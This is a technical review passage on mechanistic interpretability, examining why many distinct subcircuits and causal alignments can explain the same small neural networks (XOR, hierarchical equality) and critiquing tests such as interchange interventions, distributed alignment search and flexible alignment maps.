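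In their last experiment, Méloux and colleagues moved beyond truth tables and trained an MLP to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and one output. They cut it at the first three-neuron layer, recorded that layer's output for each training image, and searched the small network that followed, where they found 3,209 perfect subcircuits.

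They argue that if the large front part has any valid subcircuit, the whole classifier has at least 3,209, because that subcircuit can be combined with each of the 3,209 in the tail. Their definition allows a subcircuit to contain every component, so the front part is a valid subcircuit of itself and the bound always holds. But these 3,209 explanations can all share the same 117,000 or so connections in the front and differ only in the tail's 21 connections. The experiment confirms that a small tail has many perfect subcircuits when it works on image data, but it provides much less evidence about the front part, where most of the computation happens.

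### How different the rivals are

The case for non-identifiability depends on whether the explanations in these totals conflict. Some of them pass only because the outputs go through a threshold. Suppose a network contains two complete copies of the counting network and adds 0.6 times the output of one to 0.4 times the output of the other. The full network then outputs exactly 0 or 1. On its own, the more heavily weighted copy outputs 0.6 for the inputs 01 and 10, which counts as 1, so its circuit error is zero. The other copy outputs 0.4 for those inputs, which counts as 0, so it fails, even though both copies do the same computation. It is also easy to match a table of only four bits. Méloux and colleagues mention a finer version of circuit error that compares the distributions behind the outputs, but their counts use the version that compares bits.

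Many interpretations also differ only in cases that never arise. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one perfect subcircuit, which has two neurons in each hidden layer. They use only six sets of cut-points, each with four combinations of gate labels. The cut-points determine every neuron's bit on every input, so the four interpretations that share a set describe the same network behavior on the truth table.

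The explanations differ on combinations of bits that no input produces. For example, when one neuron in the first layer computes NAND and the other computes NOR, NOR cannot be 1 while NAND is 0. A neuron in the second layer can then be labeled either "NAND or NOR" or a copy of NAND, because the two labels differ only for that impossible combination. An interchange intervention could force the combination and show which label is right, but Méloux and colleagues used such interventions only in the algorithm-first search.

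The six sets of cut-points exist because the neurons are graded. Each neuron in the first layer has its lowest activation on 11, a higher one on 01 and 10, and its highest on 00. A low cut-point makes it NAND and a high one makes it NOR. The interpretation needs one of each, and either neuron can play either part. The neurons in the second layer allow three readings:

- XNOR (the negation of XOR) and NAND
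- XNOR and XOR
- AND and XOR

Two choices in the first layer and three in the second give six explanations. Describing both first-layer neurons as counting the zeros in the input would remove the choice between NAND and NOR. A search restricted to Boolean gates cannot return that description, because a count can take more than two values. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) reports that hidden neurons in MLPs trained on Boolean tasks rarely take only two values, especially in early layers, although many look like gates once their activations are reduced to on or off.

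The algorithm-first counts also contain near-duplicates. The four formulas that had perfect mappings in the second XOR network all compute XOR as OR without AND. One is (x1 NAND x2) AND (x1 OR x2). Another is NOT((x1 AND x2) OR (x1 NOR x2)), which De Morgan's laws turn into the first. Their mappings use the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas compute XOR in this way and then combine the result with OR once more, which changes nothing. They are also equivalent to each other by De Morgan's laws. Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude trivial variations such as negated gates, but their counts still include these.

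These objections lower the totals, but more than one explanation remains. In the second network, either of two neurons in the first layer can carry the OR, and rewriting the formula does not remove that choice. The conflict is deeper in the main example, where one algorithm uses the variable x1 AND NOT x2, which distinguishes the input 10 from 01, and the other uses OR and NAND, which do not. Relabelling cannot turn one algorithm into the other, yet both map perfectly onto the same trained network.

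Redundancy can cause this. A network could contain a counting network and a detector network side by side, and then both explanations would be true but incomplete. A later paper from the same group, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), works through the simplest case. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. Deleting either neuron leaves the output equal to X, so there are three perfect subcircuits: A alone, B alone, and the two together.

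In this case, interventions show that the explanation must contain both A and B. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that contains only A. IIA is stricter than circuit error because it includes interventions like this one, which amounts to transplanting A's value from another input. In a larger network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the pathways. Different algorithms can also have high IIA on the same network, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that with sufficiently flexible mappings a perfect match always exists.

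### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues doubt that sparsity, meaning fewer neurons and connections, is enough to choose between the explanations. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they see no good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

The example with two copies of X supports them. The subcircuits containing only A or only B are the same size, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so a preference that treats the two neurons alike can't distinguish them. Both subcircuits are also smaller than the correct explanation, which contains both neurons. A preference for sparsity therefore rules out the only subcircuit that predicts the interventions correctly.

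The meaning of "smallest" is also unclear. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a toy network whose output is the XOR of five intermediate values to distinguish four notions of a minimal subcircuit. The second and third values always cancel each other, and so do the fourth and fifth. Deleting both values in a pair leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one can change it. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at a subcircuit larger than the smallest one.

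Researchers could also train networks to be sparse. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tried this with small MLPs on Boolean tasks, using methods such as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Sparsity was only weakly correlated with uniqueness, while wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent subcircuits. So sparsity may reduce the number of candidate explanations, but it is a poor way to tell which one is right.

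Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation may not need to be unique. On a pragmatic account, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a system, and several explanations may do so equally well. The researchers point to a dispute over whether one method for finding variables in networks produces illusions. Its defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still allow prediction and manipulation. In their conference poster, Méloux and colleagues write that uniqueness may be unnecessary for prediction or control, but that its absence becomes a problem for anyone who expects interpretability to reveal how a network works.

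The pragmatic reply accepts too many explanations when the goal is to control the network. Someone who believes that only A carries the signal will expect the output to stay at 0 after A is switched off, but B still carries the signal. All three explanations predict the network's ordinary outputs, but only one predicts what happens when somebody changes the network. The pragmatic reply works when the explanations agree about every intervention a user might make, so it would cover formulas that differ by De Morgan's laws, but not two subcircuits in different neurons.

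Méloux and colleagues also consider whether finding a single explanation is possible. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison fits explanations that no experiment can tell apart, but a researcher can tell apart many of the ones they counted by setting any neuron to any value and seeing which explanation fails.

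Méloux and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to large language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) have since found several valid subcircuits for one behaviour in pretrained language models too. For researchers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues recommend combining several tests and making each one stricter. For example, an explanation should account for all the states of the network and give a causal reason for every component it leaves out. Other researchers have tried such tests on networks almost identical to these XOR networks.

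## Choosing between subcircuits that all compute XOR

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer unruly abstractions, tries to choose between the perfect subcircuits of an XOR network. It asks only which neurons and connections belong in the explanation, not which gate each neuron computes. The tests measure faithfulness, which is how closely a subcircuit's behaviour matches the full network's. They first compare outputs, then change single neurons, and finally swap the values of whole groups of neurons between two runs.

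### The network and the candidates

The author describes a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one logit with a threshold of zero. The neurons use tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Training minimised binary cross-entropy, which for a logit z is log(1 + e^(−z)) when the label is 1 and log(1 + e^z) when it is 0. Neither expression reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the logits further from the threshold. Méloux and colleagues instead trained their networks towards outputs of 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.5.

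Each subcircuit has a node mask, which specifies which neurons to keep, and an edge mask, which specifies which connections to keep between them. Several node masks were perfect, meaning that they gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these did not contain one another. Each perfect node mask also had several perfect edge masks. Preferring the subcircuit with the fewest connections did not leave a single candidate, because two subcircuits could have the same neurons and the same number of connections but keep different connections. The author therefore compared the node masks first, each with its most complete edge mask, and left the other edge variants for later. The two leading candidates were subcircuits 34 and 44.

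The stated width of two neurons per layer is hard to square with these results. A subcircuit with one neuron in each hidden layer cannot compute XOR. Its logit can only rise, or only fall, as the weighted sum of the inputs grows, so it can do no more than a single thresholded neuron. In a network of the stated width, a perfect subcircuit that leaves out any hidden neuron must therefore leave out exactly one, and it then needs every remaining connection:

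- If the missing neuron is in the second layer, both inputs must reach both first-layer neurons. Otherwise raising x2, say, would push the logit the same way whether x1 was 0 or 1, and XOR requires opposite pushes.
- If the missing neuron is in the first layer, the one that is left must receive both inputs and feed both second-layer neurons. Otherwise the logit could again only rise or only fall.

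Such a subcircuit has no perfect edge variants, yet the author found several for subcircuit 34, which leaves neurons out, so the network was probably wider. The author gives three neurons per layer as an example of a size small enough to search. That width would allow edge variants and 64 choices of hidden neurons, enough for labels such as 34 and 44. Four hidden neurons allow only 16 choices.

The only known ground truth in this task is the XOR truth table. The tests can rank the candidate subcircuits, but there is no known correct subcircuit to compare the top-ranked one against. The task therefore doesn't support the author's claim that anyone can check whether a method finds the right subcircuit.

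### Outputs on and off the truth table

All the candidate subcircuits match the network on the four rows of the truth table once the threshold turns logits into bits. But the threshold can hide large differences, since a logit of 0.1 and a logit of 8 both count as 1. *How Far Can Observation Take Us* therefore also examines the logits and inputs that are not in the table.

Adding random noise to the inputs made every subcircuit disagree with the full network some of the time, but it did not show whether 34 or 44 matched the network better. Around the input 00, the logits of 44 seemed to follow the full network's more closely, while 34 gave the same bit as the network more often. These two measures can conflict. If the full network's logit is 0.3, a subcircuit with a logit of −0.1 is close but gives the wrong bit, while one with a logit of 5 is far off but gives the right bit. The choice of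 measure depends on whether the explanation should cover only the network's answer or also its margin.

The author then tested inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). The author takes the correct answer there to be 1, based on an idealised boundary between the two classes, but the truth table does not imply this. At (0, 10) the counting network gives 10 − 2·9 = −8, which counts as 0, and the detector network gives 10, which counts as 1, although both compute XOR perfectly. Faithfulness does not depend on the correct answer, because the subcircuit only has to do what the full network does. The two leading candidates remained tied on these inputs too.

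The author trained the network behind these results with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.2 on its inputs. An input of 0 then rises above 0.5 only about 0.6% of the time, so the examples fill the area around each corner of the square and rarely cross into the area around another corner. The author also trained a network with practically no noise (σ = 0.001). Its training examples lay almost exactly on the four corners, so they hardly constrained its behaviour anywhere else.

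In the low-noise network, some individual tests separated the candidates more clearly, but their rankings conflicted. Subcircuit 44 withstood noise better than subcircuit 47, but 47 did better on inputs far outside the training range. For some inputs and noise levels, a subcircuit gave the right answer more often than the full network. This makes it a worse explanation of the network, because a faithful subcircuit should also get a noisy input wrong when the full network does.

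The author also plotted where each subcircuit's answer switches between 0 and 1. In the network trained with noise, the two leading subcircuits' boundaries stayed fairly close to the ideal one. In the other network, the two subcircuits behaved very differently away from the corners, a difference that a test on the four inputs cannot reveal. The author suggests that output tests are only as reliable as the full network's match to the ideal boundary, but calls this "suggestive, not conclusive".

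That caution is right, because the comparison involves one network at each noise level. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect subcircuits in one XOR network and 59 in another of the same size, so the reversal might come from the particular training runs. Also, the label "subcircuit 44" refers to the same positions in both networks, but the neurons in those positions may compute different things. Méloux and colleagues provide better evidence, in their averages, that training noise changes which subcircuits are perfect, but they did not examine how candidates rank on different tests.

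Output tests also have a limit that more data cannot remove. However large the region of inputs, there is always a larger one in which two candidates might part ways. Sampling adds a separate problem, because it leaves gaps between the tested points, and this one has a solution. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a subcircuit C of a network G counts as input-robust if

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a chosen distance of the reference inputs,

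where δ is the largest difference allowed and the excluded neurons stay at fixed values. To check this, the researchers join a copy of the subcircuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then either proves that the outputs stay within δ throughout the region or fails to do so. In their experiments on image classifiers, even tiny perturbations broke the agreement of subcircuits found by sampling. An XOR network is small enough for such a proof, but several candidates might well pass.

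### Changing one neuron at a time

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. In underspecification, there are too few observations to choose between explanations, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own, and the remedy is to use more targeted interventions. Perfect subcircuits that do not contain one another could indicate overdetermination, so interventions are the natural next step.

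In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the author intervened on neurons inside and outside each subcircuit. When a neuron belongs to the subcircuit, setting it to a new value should change the subcircuit's output and the full network's output in the same way. When a neuron is excluded, changing it in the full network should make little difference. The author ran both tests with values that the neuron takes on ordinary inputs and with values far outside that range:

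| Neuron changed | New value | A faithful subcircuit should | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the subcircuit | Normal | Change its output as the full network does | 34 slightly better than 44 |
| In the subcircuit | Extreme | Change its output as the full network does | Most candidates pass |
| Excluded | Normal | Still match, as the full network's output barely moves | 34 and 44 both pass |
| Excluded | Extreme | Still match, as the full network's output barely moves | Every candidate fails |

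The author suspects that setting neurons inside the subcircuit to extreme values reveals little because tanh saturates. If a first-layer neuron has a weight of 2 into a second-layer neuron and is set to 50, the second-layer neuron receives about 100 and outputs 1, whatever the other neurons contribute. The full network and the subcircuit then end up in nearly the same state. Setting a second-layer neuron to an extreme value is an even weaker test. These neurons feed the logit directly, so setting one to v changes the logit by w(v − h), where w is its output weight and h its previous value. The weight is the same in both networks and h lies between −1 and 1. With v = 50, the change is between 49w and 51w in both, so almost any subcircuit passes.

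The arithmetic makes the failure of every candidate in the last row almost inevitable, although the author concludes from it that the boundary between the explanation and everything else "leaks". Suppose the full network's logit is 4 and an excluded second-layer neuron has an output weight of 0.5. Since tanh keeps the neuron between −1 and 1, no value it can really take moves the logit by more than 1, and the answer stays the same. Setting the neuron to −20 lowers the logit by about 10 and flips the answer. Any subcircuit that leaves out a neuron with a nonzero output weight would fail in the same way, even if it described the network's normal operation perfectly.

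The author argues that extreme values matter because real hardware makes errors. If a fault changed a neuron outside the subcircuit that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, the refusals might change too. The author also notes that rounding differences between hardware set-ups can change a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. A serious fault could produce an extreme value, so the last row matters to someone who needs a guarantee against faults. Rounding errors are tiny, though, and in this network they correspond to small changes in normal values, and both candidates passed the test for those.

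*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a more useful standard between these two. A subcircuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's for every combination of values that the excluded neurons can reach on a continuous region of inputs. This covers far more than a few sampled values but leaves out values such as −20 that no input can produce.

The author averaged the four scores "naively", and candidate 34 came out narrowly ahead, but the author was not convinced by the result. The average gives equal weight to a test that most candidates pass and one that all of them fail. According to the author, the two candidates differ noticeably only in the first row, so the overall result depends on one small difference.

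The tests inside the subcircuit set a neuron to the same value there and in the full network, which assumes that the two interventions correspond. The author acknowledges that this mapping is natural but not necessarily correct. A second-layer neuron receives fewer inputs in the subcircuit, so its normal range may shift, and a value of 0.4 there could play the same role as 0.9 in the full network. When subcircuits have similar scores, the choice of mapping can determine which one scores best. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, which found that faithfulness scores based on ablation are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method.

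### Swapping values between two runs

For the last set of tests, in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the author treated the whole subcircuit as one component and all the excluded neurons as its environment. Each test uses two runs of the full network, one on a "clean" input and one on a "corrupted" input. The researcher copies the values of one group of neurons from one run into the other and checks whether the network gives the clean output:

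| Test | Run that receives the values | Values copied into it | The subcircuit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The subcircuit's clean values | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | The subcircuit's corrupted values | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | The excluded neurons' clean values | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Clean | The excluded neurons' corrupted values | The clean output remains |

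The earlier example shows how the tests work. Neurons A and B both copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. The candidate subcircuit contains only A. X is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

- **Sufficiency:** With X at 0, setting A to 1 brings back the clean output of 1, so the subcircuit passes.
- **Necessity:** With X at 1, setting A to 0 changes nothing, because B is still 1. The subcircuit fails.
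- **Completeness:** With X at 0, setting B to 1 brings back the clean output without any help from A. The subcircuit fails.
- **Independence:** With X at 1, setting B to 0 changes nothing, because A is still 1. The subcircuit passes.

If the clean and corrupted inputs trade places, all four results reverse, so a fair score has to average over both directions.

In this example, sufficiency and independence must give the same result, because both end with A at its clean value and B at its corrupted value. Necessity and completeness must also match each other, for the same reason. In the XOR network, the scores within each pair differed. Many subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity, but subcircuit 34 alone had the highest score on completeness and on independence.

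The likely reason is that the XOR network has a second hidden layer, which it recalculates after a change in the first. Suppose a second-layer neuron in the subcircuit receives a connection from an excluded first-layer neuron. In the independence test, the researcher corrupts the excluded neuron, and the corruption spreads into the subcircuit when the network recalculates the second layer. In the sufficiency test, the researcher holds the second-layer neuron at its clean value, so the corruption can't affect it. A subcircuit that keeps the entire second layer cannot fail the sufficiency test, since the logit then depends only on clean values. It cannot fail the necessity test either, as long as the two inputs have different answers. Completeness and independence are harder to pass because they let the excluded neurons affect the subcircuit. The author likewise attributes the difference between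 candidates to the effect of the environment.

This is better evidence for candidate 34 than the averaged score, because two tests single out the same candidate, but it is still weak. The author calculated the scores on the four ideal inputs, which give only eight ordered pairs of clean and corrupted inputs with different XOR values. All these scores come from one trained network, and one candidate will often score highest by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on comparison networks, such as one with the same architecture and random weights or one that is only partly trained. If one candidate stood out just as clearly in random networks that happen to compute XOR, the result for 34 would be little evidence about what training produced.

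### Whether completeness favours larger subcircuits

A subcircuit that contains the whole network automatically passes the completeness test, because there are no excluded neurons to copy into the corrupted run to restore the clean output. It passes the independence test for the same reason. If subcircuit 34 alone had the highest score, the author must have left the full network out of the ranking. More generally, larger subcircuits have an advantage because they leave fewer neurons outside that can restore or disturb the output.

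Larger subcircuits do not always do better on these tests. A simplified version of the XOR toy model from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* has three neurons that carry x2, x1 and x1, and its output is the XOR of all three. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. A subcircuit containing only the first neuron passes the independence test, because the two excluded copies change together and still cancel. A subcircuit that also contains one copy of x1 fails, because corrupting the other copy alone can flip the output. Completeness and independence therefore depend on whether a subcircuit splits up neurons that work together, as well as on its size.

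The four scores don't penalize extra neurons, so they can fairly rank only subcircuits of the same size. Ranking subcircuit 34 above 44 is much less meaningful if 34 keeps more neurons. Reporting the number of neurons kept beside each score would address this, as would comparing each candidate with every other subcircuit of its size, which is easy in a network this small.

### The remaining tie between connections

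After choosing subcircuit 34, the author returned to its edge variants. All of them had the same scores, including some that did not contain one another. The author sees this as a new layer of non-identifiability and suggests that activation-based methods may have reached their limit.

The tie may result from the design of the test. The swaps copy neuron values inside the full network, where every connection is still in place. Two edge variants of 34 have the same neurons, so the swaps copy the same values for both and must give the same scores. Other activation-based tests can tell the variants apart. One is to run each variant on its own under noise, which would separate them whenever a missing connection changes the logit enough. Another is to corrupt a single connection by giving one receiving neuron the sender's corrupted value while every other neuron receives the clean one. The output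 should change if that connection matters.

Some of these ties may not need breaking. *Explanation Multiplicity* describes research by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, so choosing one may show only which one the search happened to find. Edge variants that keep the same neurons are good candidates for a group of equivalent circuits, but they belong to one only if they also agree when someone changes the neurons or the inputs. The swaps inside the full network cannot test that.

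The author planned to continue in parameter space, studying the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, is one such method. The LessWrong page of unruly abstractions lists the sequence's introduction and its three experimental posts, but no post on parameter space.

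## Searching for Boolean variables in groups of neurons

The interchange interventions on the XOR networks copied the values of particular neurons from one run into another. But a network can also represent a variable as a pattern across a whole layer, with each neuron contributing to other patterns too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for such patterns.

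### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues' main test on small networks was a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to say whether the first pair matches exactly when the second pair does. The natural algorithm has two Boolean intermediate variables. E1 is 1 if w = x, and E2 is 1 if y = z. The label is E1 XNOR E2, the negation of XOR:

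| Objects | E1 | E2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each object is a random list of real numbers, so nobody can check every input, as they could with a truth table. The correct labels are known, but other algorithms produce them too. Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores only E1 and one that stores only a copy of w. Both compute the rest in a single final step.

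### Why the axes matter

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND. It has two hidden neurons and no nonlinear function between the layers:

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output is 1 if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only for the input 11.

Suppose h1 carries x1 and h2 carries x2. With base 01 and source 11, the algorithm takes x1 = 1 from the source, keeps x2 = 1 and returns 1. In the network, replacing h1 with its value from the source raises it from −0.34 to 0.60. The logit is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network returns 0, which does not match the algorithm's output.

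The weights in this network rotate the input by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden layer back gives two coordinates that equal x1 and x2. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then rotates the result by 20 degrees again, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. The logit is 0.08, and the network returns 1 as predicted. The algorithm therefore fits the layer as a whole, although its variables do not correspond to individual neurons.

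### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it:

1. Freeze the network, choose a hidden layer and decide how many directions, k, each variable gets.
2. Multiply the layer's activations h by an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles. Assign the first k coordinates of Rh to E1 and the next k to E2. Any others belong to neither.
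3. Run the network on a base input and on one or two source inputs, and replace the base's coordinates for a variable with a source's.
4. Multiply by R⁻¹ to turn the coordinates back into neuron activations, and run the remaining layers.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and calculate a loss from the difference between the two outputs.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat.

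If both variables come from sources, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹(P0·R·h_base + P1·R·h_source1 + P2·R·h_source2),

where P1 keeps only the coordinates for E1, P2 those for E2, and P0 the rest.

For example, let the base be A, A, B, B and the source for E1 be C, D, E, E. After the swap, the algorithm has E1 = 0 from the source and E2 = 1 from the base, so its answer changes from 1 to 0. The network's answer should change too. IIA is again the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, and guessing gives about 50%.

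The researcher has to choose k by hand. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it along with the rotation.

### Results on small networks

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 ReLU neurons on 1.92 million examples. The networks were perfect on objects they had not seen before. For each algorithm, the researchers then trained a rotation on 640,000 swaps. These are the results for 16 neurons per layer and k = 8, with two comparisons that use neurons instead of rotated directions:

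| Variables and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| E1 only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copy of w, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| E1 and E2, best window of adjacent neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| E1 and E2, neurons closest to the learned directions | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training swaps. Even one direction per variable gave 0.88 in the first layer.

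The directions for E1 might encode the objects w and x rather than whether they match. Geiger and colleagues tested this by training a second rotation inside those directions to look for w, and its IIA was only 0.51. They conclude that the network represents equality itself. In a language model, the same test separated an apparent representation of a relation between two words almost perfectly into representations of the individual words, so the test can detect separate representations of the two items when they are present.

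The comparison with single neurons is weaker than it looks because the brute-force search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The last row of the table shows that the search missed a much better set in layer 1. An exhaustive search like Méloux and colleagues' might have found an even better one.

DAS can also miss good alignments. A rotation that works for E1 and E2 together also works for E1 alone, so on the same network the second row should score at least as well as the first. Its lower score in layer 1 suggests that gradient descent got stuck, so a low IIA is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

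In layer 3, however, no rotation could have succeeded. The network's answer depends on a weighted sum of that layer's activations, which can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the rotated coordinates. The coordinates for E1 and E2 therefore contribute separate terms to the sum. A threshold on such a sum cannot compute XNOR, for the same reason that a single neuron cannot compute XOR.

As a control, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, which performed at chance on the task. In small networks the IIA also stayed at chance, which they took as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. However, the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input values, which shows that DAS can find structure to exploit in a large enough network even when the network has learned nothing.

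### The theorem about unrestricted maps

Nothing in the definition of a match requires a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and three colleagues, allows any invertible function of a layer's activations, which they call an alignment map. Their theorem is that, for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map gives a perfect IIA if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
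- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that fit the order of the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two stages. The first gives each activation pattern that an input can produce new coordinates, any one of which identifies the pattern. This is possible because there are more real numbers than patterns. The coordinate for E1 then contains everything about the source input, including the value of E1, and the spare coordinate contains everything about the base input.

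A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, and most such combinations never occur in an ordinary run. The proof can therefore map each new combination back to any unused activation pattern. The chosen pattern is one from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's output after the swap. There are always enough unused patterns, again because there are more real numbers than combinations.

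The map is in effect an enormous lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the perfect match provides no evidence that the network calculates E1 or anything else in the algorithm.

The second assumption excludes some networks, including both hand-built XOR networks. In the counting network, the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same hidden values, 1 and 0. The detector algorithm needs the variable x1 AND NOT x2, which is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. No map from the hidden values can compute this variable, so the counting network cannot match the detector algorithm at that layer. Similarly, the detector network cannot match an algorithm that uses OR, because its two neurons are zero for both 00 and 11, while OR is 0 for 00 and 1 for 11.

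Larger networks lose less information about their inputs. In each of ten checks, Sutter et al. found no two inputs among 1.28 million that produced the same activations in a trained hierarchical equality network.

### Flexible maps on trained and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. To test whether they could find one, the researchers repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. One left the neurons as they were and chose among them greedily, one was the usual orthogonal matrix, and one was an invertible neural network. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others.

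With the orthogonal matrix, the results resembled those of Geiger and colleagues, including the sharp fall in the third layer. With the invertible network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers for both algorithms that use equality. As the paper defines the network being studied, only a weighted sum and a choice of the larger output follow the third layer, and these cannot compute XNOR from separate contributions. The invertible network must therefore have carried out the last step of the algorithm itself, which explains the high IIA in that layer.

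The most flexible maps also scored above 80% IIA in the first layer of networks with random weights. The test swaps were new, so this was not just memorisation. Simpler maps scored poorly at first and improved as the network learned the task.

The algorithm that copies w stayed near 50% with every map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The invertible network was apparently too small to represent that map. When the researchers trained the network on only 1,000 swaps, it reached more than 99% on those swaps, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55%.

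Distances between activation patterns suggest why. In the third layer, the closest patterns with the same values of E1 and E2 were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest with different values were about 0.015 apart. The network had pushed inputs with the same two equalities close together, which made it hard to identify the object w using the map. So maps of limited size still worked better for variables that the network had made easy to read. This is some evidence about the network, but the scores on random weights show how unreliable such evidence is.

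### What a linear map assumes

An orthogonal matrix for 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters, so it cannot set the result of each of a million swaps independently. This restriction matters in the third layer, where a rotation has to fail but a more flexible map can succeed.

The restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each variable occupies its own directions in a layer. Suppose that one neuron carries 2a + b, where a and b are bits, and that the next layer can recover both bits from the four values 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the base has a = 0 and b = 1, the neuron is at 1. If the source has a = 1 and b = 0, it is at 2. Copying only a from the source to the base should give 3. But if the researcher rotates this neuron together with an idle one and swaps one coordinate, the neuron's new value is always a weighted average of 1 and 2. It can't reach 3, so DAS would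 miss a variable that the network uses.

Geiger and colleagues had already noted that a nonlinear map might sometimes be right, though harder to find. The dilemma in the later paper's title is that nobody has a principled rule for how flexible the map should be. Researchers using a strict map can miss real variables, but a flexible map can lead them to find variables that aren't there. Researchers who train classifiers to read information out of hidden layers have argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it.

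A related problem in philosophy is that almost any physical system counts as running any program if the mapping between the two is loose enough. Many philosophers expected requirements about cause and effect to rule this out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which Geiger co-wrote, describes the theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind, because it applies to a definition that already includes such requirements.

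### Testing the map on new inputs

One reply is that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so researchers should test whether a learned map works on inputs unlike those it was trained on. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this. Its flexible maps reached perfect IIA on a task about who receives an object, even in language models with random weights, but they failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

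The forum post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic* gives a much simpler example of how a narrow set of inputs can mislead. If a network's two inputs are always equal, an explanation can pass the test while identifying the wrong input as the cause of the output. The error appears only when the inputs differ.

Testing a map on new inputs is useful but not sufficient. The maps for random hierarchical equality networks worked on new objects because those objects came from the same distribution as the training objects. Researchers still have to decide how different the test inputs should be from the training inputs.

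### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also give false evidence of a variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can connect a property that the network ignores to an output that the property does not control.

An example with two neurons shows how an intervention can make an unused neuron look like a cause. Let neuron g be 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, and suppose that nothing later in the network uses it. Let neuron s determine the output. Define the coordinates u = g and v = s − 3g, so that s = v + 3u. Copying u from a source with g = 1 into a base with g = −1, with v fixed, raises s by 6. This can flip the output, even though g and s are connected only through the map that defines the coordinates.

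Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce a perfect match in this way under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs by the property, another must control the output, and the inputs within each group must lie close enough together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so ordinary DAS can also produce a match in this way.

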